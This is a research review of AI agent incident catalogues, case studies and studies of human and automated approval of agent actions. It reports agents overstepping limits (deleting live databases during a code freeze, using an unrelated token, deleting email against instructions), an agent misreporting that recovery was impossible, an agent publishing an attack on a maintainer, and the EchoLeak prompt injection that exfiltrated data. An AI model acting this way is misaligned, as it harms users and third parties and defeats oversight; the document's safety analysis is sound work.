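Kumar and colleagues built the Agent Incident Registry by searching 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, researchers' disclosures, court records and news reports. They found 602 candidates, merged 115 duplicates and kept 487 records of events made public between 2022 and September 2026. Each record needed a source they could open and a quotation from it describing the event. They set aside 52 leads that didn't meet this standard.

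One curator labelled the records and a second person checked them. The checker could see the curator's choices, so nobody knows how often two people labelling separately would agree. The researchers work for a company that sells agent-security products, and they declare this as a conflict of interest.

The autonomy label depends on how independently the agent acted during the incident, regardless of how it was marketed. An assistant acts within a request its user has just made. An approval-gated agent needs confirmation for important steps, while a semi-autonomous agent works through a task without approval for each command. A fully autonomous agent runs continuously with no human check.

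In 336 of the records, a generative AI system took the action itself. Most of the others involve attacks on AI systems, people acting on an AI system's output, or machines such as self-driving cars. Of the 336, 81 (24%) involved realised harm, meaning damage to a real party rather than a weakness that was only demonstrated. The table gives the number with realised harm out of all records in each group.

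| How the event became public | Assistant | Approval-gated | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack in the wild | 2 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 24 of 35 | 17 of 17 |
| Failure with no attacker | 4 of 4 | 1 of 1 | 16 of 17 | 13 of 16 |
| Vulnerability disclosure | 1 of 57 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 74 | 1 of 20 |
| Research demonstration | 0 of 19 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 43 | 1 of 6 |
| **All records** | **7 of 83 (8%)** | **2 of 25 (8%)** | **40 of 169 (24%)** | **32 of 59 (54%)** |

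In the bottom row, harm is more than six times as common among fully autonomous agents as among assistants. The rows above it suggest that this gap may come from the mix of incident types at each level rather than from autonomy itself. Researchers who find a flaw usually report it before anyone gets hurt, so only 3 of the 242 disclosures and demonstrations involved harm, compared with 78 of the 94 attacks in the wild and failures with no attacker.

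These real-world events make up 8% of the assistant records, 8% of the approval-gated records, 31% of the semi-autonomous records and 56% of the fully autonomous records. These percentages are very close to the shares with harm, so the bottom row mostly measures what share of the records at each level came from researchers.

A single prolific source can change the figures a lot. One security website supplied 75 of the 336 records, none of which involved realised harm. Excluding it raises the overall share of records with realised harm from 24% to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%, even though the danger from the agents is unchanged.

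### Adjusting for where the records came from

Statisticians correct for uneven mixes like this with a method called standardisation. A town full of retired people will have a higher death rate than a university town even if people of the same age are equally healthy in both. To compare the towns fairly, a statistician takes the death rate at each age in each town and works out what each town's overall rate would be if both had the same mix of ages.

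Here, the route by which an event became public takes the place of age. Among the 336 records, 17% are attacks in the wild, 11% are failures with no attacker, and the rest are disclosures and demonstrations. Semi-autonomous agents caused harm in 69% of their attacks, 94% of their failures with no attacker, and none of the rest. With the overall mix, their share would be:

0.17 × 69% + 0.11 × 94% ≈ 22%

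Kumar and colleagues standardised the full catalogue of 487 records. The middle row below shows the same method applied to the 336 records in the earlier table.

| | Assistant | Approval-gated | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 336 records, unadjusted | 8% | 8% | 24% | 54% |
| 336 records, standardised | 23% | 28% | 22% | 32% |
| All 487 records, standardised | 42% | 41% | 34% | 45% |

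The steep rise disappears. Fully autonomous agents still have the highest share, but only slightly, and semi-autonomous agents now have the lowest. These small differences mean very little, since the approval-gated figure of 28% depends on two real-world events and would have been 11% if the one attack among them had failed.

Standardisation doesn't show that autonomy is harmless either. How an event becomes public depends partly on whether it did damage. An unsupervised agent that deletes a live database may well make the news, while a reviewer who stops the same deletion probably won't tell anyone. If less supervision leads to more real-world failures, adjusting for the share of real-world failures removes part of the effect the comparison is meant to find. Kumar and colleagues say that separating records by route is not a causal adjustment.

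Even a flawed version of this table is impossible for permissions, because tool access is unknown for all 487 records. Information on agents' authority, the reversibility of their actions and the size of financial losses is too sparse to analyse, and for 390 records the sources contain no information on how any controls performed. Someone who searched the registry for predictors of harm could easily conclude that autonomy matters more than permissions, because the data include autonomy but not permissions.

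### What other collections record

A larger collection has the same gap. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers 695 incidents from two public databases, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database. It classes 453 as low autonomy, where a person was involved in each thing the system did, and 242 as high autonomy, where the system took the lead. Two people separately coded 139 of the incidents, and their agreement score on autonomy was 0.95, where 1 is perfect, so people can make at least this rough distinction consistently from public reports.

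All 12 types of failure in the catalogue occurred at both levels of autonomy, though some were much more common at one. In 60 incidents, people could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it before it took effect, and 54 of those 60 involved high autonomy. Unhealthy dependence on an AI system accounted for another 54 cases, of which only 5 involved high autonomy. These counts fit the idea that unsupervised agents leave people less time to react, but they don't show how often either kind of agent fails.

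The two groups also differ in more than autonomy. Many of the low-autonomy examples are chatbots that invented news stories or encouraged unhealthy attachments, while the high-autonomy examples include agents that could delete files or spend money. The high-autonomy incidents are mostly more recent. Incident reports rarely describe approval requirements or the scope of agents' actions consistently, so the researchers could not code for them to separate these influences. As a result, an agent whose user approved its plan is in the same group as one whose user saw only a summary afterwards.

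In *The CASE Framework*, Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) coded 62 incidents by whether the controls that failed were on a single agent, on groups of agents, in human oversight, or in operations such as monitoring. They attributed 84% to controls on a single agent, which include least privilege. This figure is limited support for permission grades because it partly reflects their coding rule. They assigned each incident to the earliest layer that would have stopped the incident had that layer worked properly, and controls on a single agent come first. If either a narrower database account or an attentive reviewer could have prevented a deletion, it counts as a failure of the agent's controls.

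They also listed other controls that contributed to each incident, and human oversight was among them in 69% of incidents. However, AI models did the initial coding of the incidents, and the lists from two companies' models had an average overlap of only 0.17, where 1 means identical. The models also disagreed about which systems counted as agents, and resolving those disagreements increased the collection from 50 incidents to 62.

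*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) narrows 7,246 public records to 344 cases relevant to businesses, including 188 with no outside attacker. Halamish and Tokarev did the research for Cyera, a security company with a commercial interest in the problem. Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026), for example, describes agents escaping a test environment and announces the launch of the company's Agent Guardian product.

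Cyera's categories mostly describe the damage, such as 65 cases of deleted data or code and 19 of financial loss. Another 59 involve poor access control, bypassed safeguards or agents gaining extra privileges. That category comes closest to grading permissions, but it doesn't record how much access the agents had in the other cases. The category totals add up to 218, not 188, and Halamish and Tokarev don't explain why.

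*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 199 incidents and comes closest of any collection to coding both autonomy and permissions. It attributes 21 of the 72 incidents that caused harm in the wild to "unchecked authority", meaning that the agent could do something serious without the confirmation, cap or tighter access that a company would impose on a person. Because this label covers both limits on autonomy (confirmation) and limits on permissions (caps and tighter access), it can't show which kind was missing.

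| Collection | Records | Autonomy | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 487 | Four levels | Unknown for every record |
| Wang, Zhu and colleagues | 695 | Two levels | Not coded |
| Telukunta and colleagues | 62 | Not coded | Only as one of several failed controls |
| Halamish and Tokarev | 188 | Not coded | Only where access control was the problem |
| Wang, Alam and colleagues | 199 | Not coded separately | Combined with missing approval |

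No public dataset appears to give both an autonomy level and a description of the agent's permissions for each incident.

### Failures that never reach a catalogue

Every collection depends on what people choose to publish. In the catalogue by Wang, Alam and colleagues, 88 of the 89 demonstrations by researchers involved an attacker, compared with 10 of the 72 incidents that caused harm in the wild. Someone who read only security research would think agents mostly fail because of attacks. Catalogues can show this difference between research and real incidents, which is useful to people who design tests. Kumar and colleagues, for example, point out that all 1,054 cases in the safety test InjecAgent involve an attacker, although their own registry contains 92 failures without one.

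The catalogues differ on how common failures without an attacker are. They make up 42% of the realised harms among the registry's 336 records, 55% of Cyera's 344 cases, and 86% of the real-world harms that Wang, Alam and colleagues collected. Some of the difference comes from inclusion rules, since Wang, Alam and colleagues exclude agents with malicious owners and count attack campaigns separately. The share of failures without an attacker matters for permission rules such as Meta's Rule of Two, which mainly protects against attackers.

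The same problem affects ordinary software faults. Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, applied one coding scheme to 397 failures described in academic papers and 1,196 from GitHub. The papers emphasised failures in planning and reasoning, while the GitHub records were concentrated in running tools and dealing with outside services. An analyst's choice of source could therefore affect whether they blame the model or the tools.

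Companies also have reasons not to disclose incidents. Halamish and Tokarev think leaked secrets and permission problems are especially underreported, because a company can often fix them before anyone outside notices. If so, catalogues probably miss some of the incidents that matter most for judging how permissions affect risk.

Even a complete list of incidents would not give incident rates without data on how much agents were used. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases between January and November 2025, then a sharp rise from December, which they link to companies adopting coding agents. The rise could mean that companies were running more agents, that agents had become more dangerous, or both.

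Catalogues also miss failed attempts. In *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, Bouke (2026) examined 22 reports of agents exceeding their limits and found that in 20 the surrounding system had let the action succeed. Because actions that the system blocks rarely lead to a report, this is weak evidence that permissions matter most. In one experiment that Bouke cites, an agent attempted a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in 3. A catalogue would contain at most those 3 and omit the 20 that the limits stopped.

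### Coding with hindsight

People who code an incident know how it ended, which can influence how they grade it. The registry uses the highest level of independent action that the agent showed in the event, so a coder might label an agent semi-autonomous because it ignored its approval gate. The incident would then count as evidence against autonomy even though the approval gate was what failed.

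Wang, Zhu and colleagues have a similar problem because they code the role people actually had when the failure happened. One of their high-autonomy examples is a fatal crash in a Tesla on Autopilot, whose driver had touched the wheel for 25 seconds in 37 minutes. Autopilot was a Level 2 feature, and SAE International's rules keep it at Level 2 even when the driver stops paying attention. Both descriptions are reasonable, but only the SAE level was available before the crash. If a grade goes up when supervision fails, it will seem to predict supervision failures very well.

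Hindsight can distort permission grades in the same way. After an agent deletes a database, its access looks excessive. Thousands of other agents may have the same access and never delete anything, but nobody reviews their permissions.

Some incident records also contain factual errors. Wang, Alam and colleagues corrected 76 of the 253 records they first collected, usually to fix a number, date or model name. According to one headline, an AI agent deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

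### The record a fair comparison needs

A useful record would describe the agent's settings before the incident as well as the damage afterwards. For a wrongful payout by the online shop's refund agent, it might look like this:

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Autonomy level in use | The agent ran overnight and nobody approved individual refunds |
| Enforced permissions | It could refund $50 at a time and $1,000 a day, and read every customer's orders |
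| Reversibility | The shop could cancel store credit until customers spent it |
| Controls | The daily cap blocked 14 more refunds, but nobody read the alert until morning |
| Loss | The agent paid out $1,000 and the shop recovered $300 |
| Matched runs | The same details for ten nights with no wrongful refunds |

The first two entries should come from software logs and the account's actual rights, so that they don't depend on what happened next. The record should also name the model and its version, since two models with identical tools can differ greatly in how easily attackers fool them. Judging whether permissions work requires records of blocked attempts, but even controlled tests often omit them. Bouke found that only 11 of 102 evaluations of agents fully distinguished blocked attempts from successful ones.

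The matched runs are the most important addition, and researchers would not need data on every run. Epidemiologists often study a rare disease by comparing patients with a sample of people who don't have it. Suppose that 60 of 100 incidents involved an agent that could change live data, as did 120 of 400 ordinary runs from the same companies and months. Suppose also that every agent in both groups worked without approval. The odds of having write access are 60 to 40 among the incidents and 120 to 280 among the ordinary runs, which gives a ratio of:

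(60 ÷ 40) ÷ (120 ÷ 280) = 3.5

Because incidents are rare, this means agents with write access had them at about 3.5 times the rate of other agents with the same autonomy. Comparing agents with the same permissions but different autonomy levels would give the same kind of figure for autonomy. The recorded losses would show whether either grade also predicts how bad incidents are. The registry can't show this because a campaign with many victims counts as one record.

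Companies may not want to share this information, but experiments can replace some of it. Wang, Alam and colleagues rebuilt 96 incidents as 108 offline simulations, nearly all with a matched version that lacked the suspected hazard. Five current models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% of runs without it.

The researchers also added defences to some of the simulations. The models caused no harm in 135 runs where a simulated user had to confirm actions. They caused harm in 26 of 730 runs with limits on tools, such as narrower credentials and spending caps, and in 98 of 352 runs where the researchers changed the scenario to get around those limits.

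The comparison between approval and permissions is unfair because the two defences were used on different sets of incidents and the researchers didn't try to get around the confirmation step. The simulated user also approved only actions requested in the task, and never got tired or distracted. A fairer experiment would run each rebuilt incident in four versions, with broad or narrow permissions and with or without approval by a real person.

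## Five incidents graded both ways

None of the catalogues records both an agent's autonomy level and its permissions, but a few incidents have public accounts detailed enough to work out both. The five below vary widely in how much the agent did alone and how much it could access. The autonomy levels are judgements based on those accounts, using Feng and colleagues' five user roles. For permissions, the main questions are what each agent could read, change and send out, and whether anyone could undo the result.

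### EchoLeak and Microsoft's office assistant

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) describes how researchers at Aim Security got it to leak data. An attacker sends an employee an email containing hidden instructions. Copilot reads the email, follows the instructions and collects sensitive information from the employee's files and messages. Copilot then puts the information into a web address that leads to the attacker's server (Willison, 2025).

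Microsoft classified the flaw as "critical", according to SecurityWeek's *'EchoLeak' AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*. But Microsoft told Goldman that it had fixed the problem before it harmed any customers, so EchoLeak is a demonstrated weakness with no documented loss.

Copilot had little autonomy. Kumar and colleagues class it as an assistant because it retrieved the email while answering a user's request, which would put it at about level 1 or 2. Goldman's article describes Copilot as scanning email in the background, which is slightly more independent. In neither account was it carrying out a long task alone. A company that ranked its AI systems by autonomy would have put Copilot near the bottom.

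A permission grade would have given a much clearer warning. Copilot had all three parts of what Willison calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to text from strangers and a way to send information out. It also had enforced limits, and Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss says Microsoft tried to block such attacks at several points. The researchers needed about three months to find a way past these defenses.

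Preventing Copilot's answers from sending data to outside addresses would probably have been the most useful single change. Employees could still have searched their email, but the attacker would not have received the stolen information. Gruss wants agents to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data, which would address the cause but is much harder. Even fixing this one flaw took Microsoft five months, because it found further problems after a first attempt in April. More supervision would have helped less, since an employee who asks Copilot an ordinary question doesn't see the theft and so can't reject it.

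### Replit and the code freeze

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, whose platform lets people make software by describing it. The agent deleted the app's live database. According to SaaStr, the business community Lemkin founded, the database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change, and repeated it in eleven warnings in capital letters. These were all stated limits. SaaStr says Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze and the agent kept making changes during it. The app also used the same database for development and live data, which Lemkin's team had not realised. No enforced limit therefore separated the agent's experiments from the live data.

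The agent was probably at level 3 or 4. Lemkin kept directing the project, but the agent planned the work and ran commands without approval for each one. An autonomy grade would have shown that nobody was checking those commands, and a permission grade that they could destroy live data. Replit, at least, could have identified both risks beforehand because it knew how its databases worked.

Separating the databases would most plausibly have prevented the loss. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced this change within days, along with better recovery tools and a planning-only mode for the agent. An approval gate might also have worked, but Lemkin was building the app without a developer, and someone who can't read a database command may approve a bad one.

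Lemkin eventually got the data back. The agent had wrongly told him that recovery was impossible, which nearly persuaded his team to give up. An action is reversible in practice only if somebody knows how to reverse it, and an agent that has just caused a problem is a poor source of advice on how to fix it.

### OpenClaw and the inbox

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, connected it to her main email account. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). OpenClaw deleted more than 200 emails.

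Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* attributes the failure to context compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long session the software compresses earlier material to make room. Yue's large inbox triggered compaction, and the instruction to wait was lost. When Yue later asked about the instruction, the agent replied that it remembered it and had violated it, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026). That reply is weak evidence against the compaction explanation, because her question had just reminded the agent of the instruction.

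The autonomy grade depends on whether an assessor looks at the instruction or the software. Yue had asked for an agent that waited for approval, which would be level 4 at most. But the approval requirement existed only in her instruction, so the agent could behave like a level 5 agent as soon as it lost that instruction. Yue tried to stop the agent from her phone, but her commands failed and she had to run to the computer to shut it down.

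A permission grade would have identified the danger without anyone having to guess whether the agent would obey. The agent could delete mail from an important account, although its task was only to make suggestions. Read-only access would have been enough for that task and would most plausibly have saved the emails. If Yue wanted the agent to delete messages once she agreed, software that blocked deletions until she approved them would have suited her better.

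Yue had some evidence that the agent was safe, because it had behaved well for weeks on a test inbox. But that inbox was smaller and less important, and testing on it left out the likely cause of failure. 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her* reports that she called the incident a "rookie mistake", though such a mistake is easy to make after weeks of successful testing.

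### PocketOS and the forgotten token

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database in nine seconds. The founder, Crane, gives a detailed account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. It ran into a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database. It used an API token, a kind of password for programs, to send the deletion command to Railway, the company that hosted the data. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment.

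Accounts differ on how the agent got this access. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* says that the agent "was allowed to operate with production-level access", which sounds like a deliberate choice. Crane says the agent found the token in a file unrelated to its task, and that PocketOS had created the token only for adding and removing web domains. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab also says that the agent found the token on the user's machine. Railway would have looked better if its customer had given the agent full access, so its agreement makes Crane's version more convincing.

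Crane and Abdelwahab still disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a safer token. Crane says every Railway token has almost unlimited rights and that users had asked for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab says tokens limited to one project or environment existed, but admits that Railway's setup process didn't make the choice obvious. They may both be largely right, because project and environment limits restrict where a token works, and Crane also objects to what it can do there. A token for managing a live site's domains might have needed access to the live project, so it might still have been able to delete the project's database.

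The stated limits included a rule against running destructive commands unless the user requested them. The agent quoted a version of this rule after breaking it. Cursor also advertised guardrails that can stop commands from altering live systems, but nothing stopped this command, and Railway's API didn't ask for confirmation.

The agent was probably at level 4 or 5 during this task, since Crane describes no approval before the deletion. An assessor could have predicted from an autonomy grade that the agent might act on a bad guess, but not that doing so could affect live data. A permission grade based on the agent's assigned workspace would have understated the risk. To find the danger, an assessor would have had to search the machine for credentials and test what each one could do. Crane says he didn't know the token could delete anything.

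A delay on deletions would most plausibly have reduced the loss. Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API deleted the volume immediately. With the same delay on the API, PocketOS could still have restored its data in minutes, even if the token had been too powerful and the agent had made the same mistake. Railway added the delay to the API within days.

PocketOS had to restore a three-month-old backup because the newer ones were on the deleted volume. On Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway had recovered the data by 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Abdelwahab says the company keeps separate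 backups for disasters, but Crane had waited more than 30 hours without learning whether recovery was possible.

### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to the code of matplotlib, a widely used free program for drawing charts. Willison (2026) recounts that Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the proposal, and that the agent replied with a link to a blog post accusing him of prejudice.

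Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new code contributions. The maintainers had also set this task aside for beginners, as Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The human-involvement rule was a stated limit, but there was also an enforced limit, which held: the agent couldn't add code unless a maintainer accepted it. The agent did its damage through a blog that anyone could have set up.

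The agent's permissions were ordinary. The operator, who later came forward anonymously, said it ran in a sandboxed virtual machine with its own accounts, so it could not access the operator's personal data. Without access to sensitive data, the agent would have satisfied Meta's Rule of Two. But a sandbox can protect an agent's owner without protecting other people from the agent.

If the agent was acting alone, an autonomy grade would have given the better warning, because the agent would be at level 5, with nobody reading its posts before they appeared. Shambaugh wasn't sure it was acting alone when he wrote his account. He thought a person might have ordered the attack, or that it might have emerged from the agent's personality file, which the agent could edit. The operator later couldn't say which model had added or changed lines in that file such as "Don't stand down". If a person did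 order the post, the agent had less autonomy and the case is closer to harassment with a new tool.

Requiring the operator to approve each post would most plausibly have prevented the harm, unless the operator wanted to publish the attack. Taking away the blog would have been less effective, because the agent could have written the same attack in a comment on the project's website.

The harm is hard to measure and harder to undo than a deletion. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its blog. The news site Ars Technica then published an article about the dispute that attributed invented quotations to him, and later admitted that they came from AI. It withdrew the article, but people had already read it.

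### Why the cases can't settle the question

In four of the five cases, the most plausible fix restricts what the agent can do or makes its actions easier to undo. The cases were chosen for contrast, so this doesn't show that permissions predict 80% of incidents. If all five had resembled the matplotlib incident, requiring approval would have seemed the best fix in every case.

The cases also cannot show how often agents with these grades fail. Suppose 50,000 developers keep a token as powerful as Crane's where an agent can find it, and one of them loses a database in a year. Crane's story would be the same if there were only 50 such developers, but the risk to each would be a thousand times higher.

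Hindsight also makes every missing control look decisive. At PocketOS, a narrower token, a confirmation step or a delay might each have prevented the loss, and separate backups would have made it much smaller. Choosing one of these as the cause is partly subjective. It is fairer to ask whether someone had a reason to add the control before the incident. Railway had a reason to add the deletion delay, since it already used one on its dashboard.

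The Cloud Security Alliance's mapping of ten incidents to its own levels has the same weakness. All ten cases had already gone wrong, so even a perfect fit couldn't show that agents at one level fail more often than at another. Because the Alliance was assessing its own framework, it also had a reason to interpret ambiguous cases in the framework's favor. In a better test, independent assessors would grade agents with and without incidents, not knowing which were which.

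The table compares the five cases on the information that an assessor could in principle have had beforehand.

| Incident | Autonomy | Most important permission | Which grade gave the clearer warning | Most useful single change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Low (1–2) | Read private data and send it out | Permissions | Block outgoing data |
| Replit | Medium to high (3–4) | Change live data | Both | Separate the databases |
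| OpenClaw inbox | Level 4 in words, 5 in practice | Delete email | Permissions | Read-only access |
| PocketOS | High (4–5) | Delete live data with a token it found | Autonomy, unless someone tested the token | Delay deletions |
| Matplotlib | Very high (5), if nobody ordered the post | Publish online | Autonomy | Approve posts |

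## Autonomy, risk and human approval in everyday use

Incident reports leave out runs in which nothing goes wrong. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) fills part of this gap with a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through Anthropic's API, which connects other companies' software to its model Claude. Anthropic had Claude score each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy.

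Risk scores range from 1, where a mistake would have no consequences, to 10, where it could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score means that the agent appears to be following explicit instructions, and a high score means that it appears to be operating independently. Anthropic grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged their scores.

| What the agents were doing | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
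| Hiding code that steals API keys | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Monitoring the health of computer systems | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Putting bug fixes into live web applications | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Moving sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |

The top two clusters have the same autonomy score but very different risk scores. A company that checked its most autonomous agents first would look at system monitoring long before patient records, although Claude rated the records four times as risky. One score therefore can't replace the other. These examples are extremes, so they don't show how often the scores differ this widely. Few clusters scored high on both.

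The risk scores are a model's estimates of what could go wrong, not records of observed harm. Anthropic considers them useful for comparing actions but not precise. It suspects that many of the riskiest clusters were security tests, and it couldn't tell whether the cryptocurrency trades really happened. The study therefore can't show whether either score predicts incidents.

About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, and 73% appeared to have a person involved. The 73% is an upper bound because Anthropic's manual check found that Claude sometimes labelled a call as involving a person when nobody was involved, but almost never made the opposite mistake. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible (for example, sending an email to a customer), though that is still about 8,000 actions in the sample.

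These averages mostly describe coding, which accounted for nearly half the calls. Agents that make many calls per task also count for more, and Anthropic left out tasks that only a few customers did, so some unusual and dangerous uses could be missing. Anthropic has since studied about 400,000 sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code, but there appears to be no newer version of the risk and autonomy scores.

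Task difficulty is another possible confounder. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. If complex tasks go wrong more often, agents with less supervision will have more failures even if supervision makes no difference.

### Why experienced users approve fewer actions

Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, which then asked for approval of each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on automatic approval of all actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

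Anthropic thinks people move from approving actions to monitoring them as they gain experience. A new user checks each action beforehand and so rarely needs to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) gives this some support. In interviews, 17 developers described setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the results. Someone who stops approving individual commands may still do all of these.

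A less reassuring explanation is approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. The extra interruptions are only weak evidence against it. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied technical context or corrections, 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more input. The two averages alone can't show whether the people who turn off approval are the ones who interrupt more.

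Code review offers better evidence of weaker checking. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared the same reviewers' early and late decisions on code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while reviewers put less effort into comments. The size of the submissions didn't change, and approval of human-written code fell over the same period. The rise persisted after the researchers controlled for calendar time, which makes it less likely that improvements in the agents' code explain it.

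Developers who check code carefully may still approve an agent's actions carelessly. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Code review can miss the resulting harm, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy were more likely to approve actions this way, as were those who knew of security incidents or worrying practices. The survey can't establish cause, but it suggests that knowing about the danger isn't enough to make people read approval prompts closely.

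*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the user approved a prompt that didn't explain what would happen. The paper gives the example of a routine-looking command to run a setup script. Approving it authorises any code in the script. These reports can't show how much automatic approval raises the risk, because they don't cover how often agents run with and without it.

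### Experiments on people supervising agents

Experiments can compare types of supervision on the same tasks. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people oversee agents that operate a computer on the live web. The researchers compared four strategies that differed in how people divided the work with the agent and how closely they stayed involved. When people supervised through a plan, agents took fewer problematic actions, but people did not become correspondingly better at stopping such actions once they were visible.

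If this holds more widely, a person who helps to plan a task may prevent more harm than one who approves each step. Claude Code users also reject plans more often than permission prompts (39% compared with 3%), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The low rejection rate for prompts doesn't prove that people are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also reject only 3% if the other 97% of actions were fine.

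A proper test of reviewers must include actions they should reject. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email and travel. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary and 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

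One group approved every action, and another approved or rejected only the actions that an AI model sent them. The last group set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of reading private data, spending, sending and deleting.

| Type of supervision | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Unrequested actions approved when prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
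| Decide what the model sends | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Write rules first | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

The model sent all seven unrequested actions to people for approval, so a person had approved every one that went ahead in that group. Writing rules helped least because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and then approved most of the assistant's requests. People in all three groups said they felt highly in control.

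Some of these approvals were probably sensible. Among people asked to approve every action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, an unrequested call that was unlikely to do much harm. Excluding that call, the share of unrequested actions they approved falls from 40% to 32%. Nobody's real money or messages were at stake either. Still, 35% let the assistant permanently delete an old timesheet, which was not part of the task.

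Checking more thoroughly doesn't always help. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong in ways that were easy to miss. Oversight failed even when people ran tests and inspected the output. Their confidence stayed about the same while their success at finding defects varied, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to whether the review worked.

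Anthropic ran the largest of these experiments, with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the test was about. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, rejected the command. They rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

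People might be more careful with their own code than in a paid study, and Anthropic published the result to justify replacing manual approval in its product. But even if the true catch rate were three times as high, most of the dangerous commands would get through. At a catch rate of 13.6%, removing the reviewer would raise expected harm by only about 16%, assuming that caught and missed actions do equal damage, whereas the Recursive Governance score is based on a fivefold increase.

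### Automated review

Some companies now use a second AI model to review an agent's actions. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes Cursor's version, Auto-review. Permission lists and a sandbox handle most actions, and a small model judges the rest by comparing each action with what the user asked for. The model can open files to check what a script would do. If it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and often finds a safer way to continue without involving the user.

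Cursor says the reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks, and that about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. Previously, some of its business customers had about 40% of actions blocked. These figures show that Auto-review interrupts people less, but not that it is safer, because Gomes and McPeak don't report how many dangerous actions it misses.

Anthropic's version, auto mode, became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most non-enterprise plans in August 2026. It checks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. When it blocks an action, Claude usually tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

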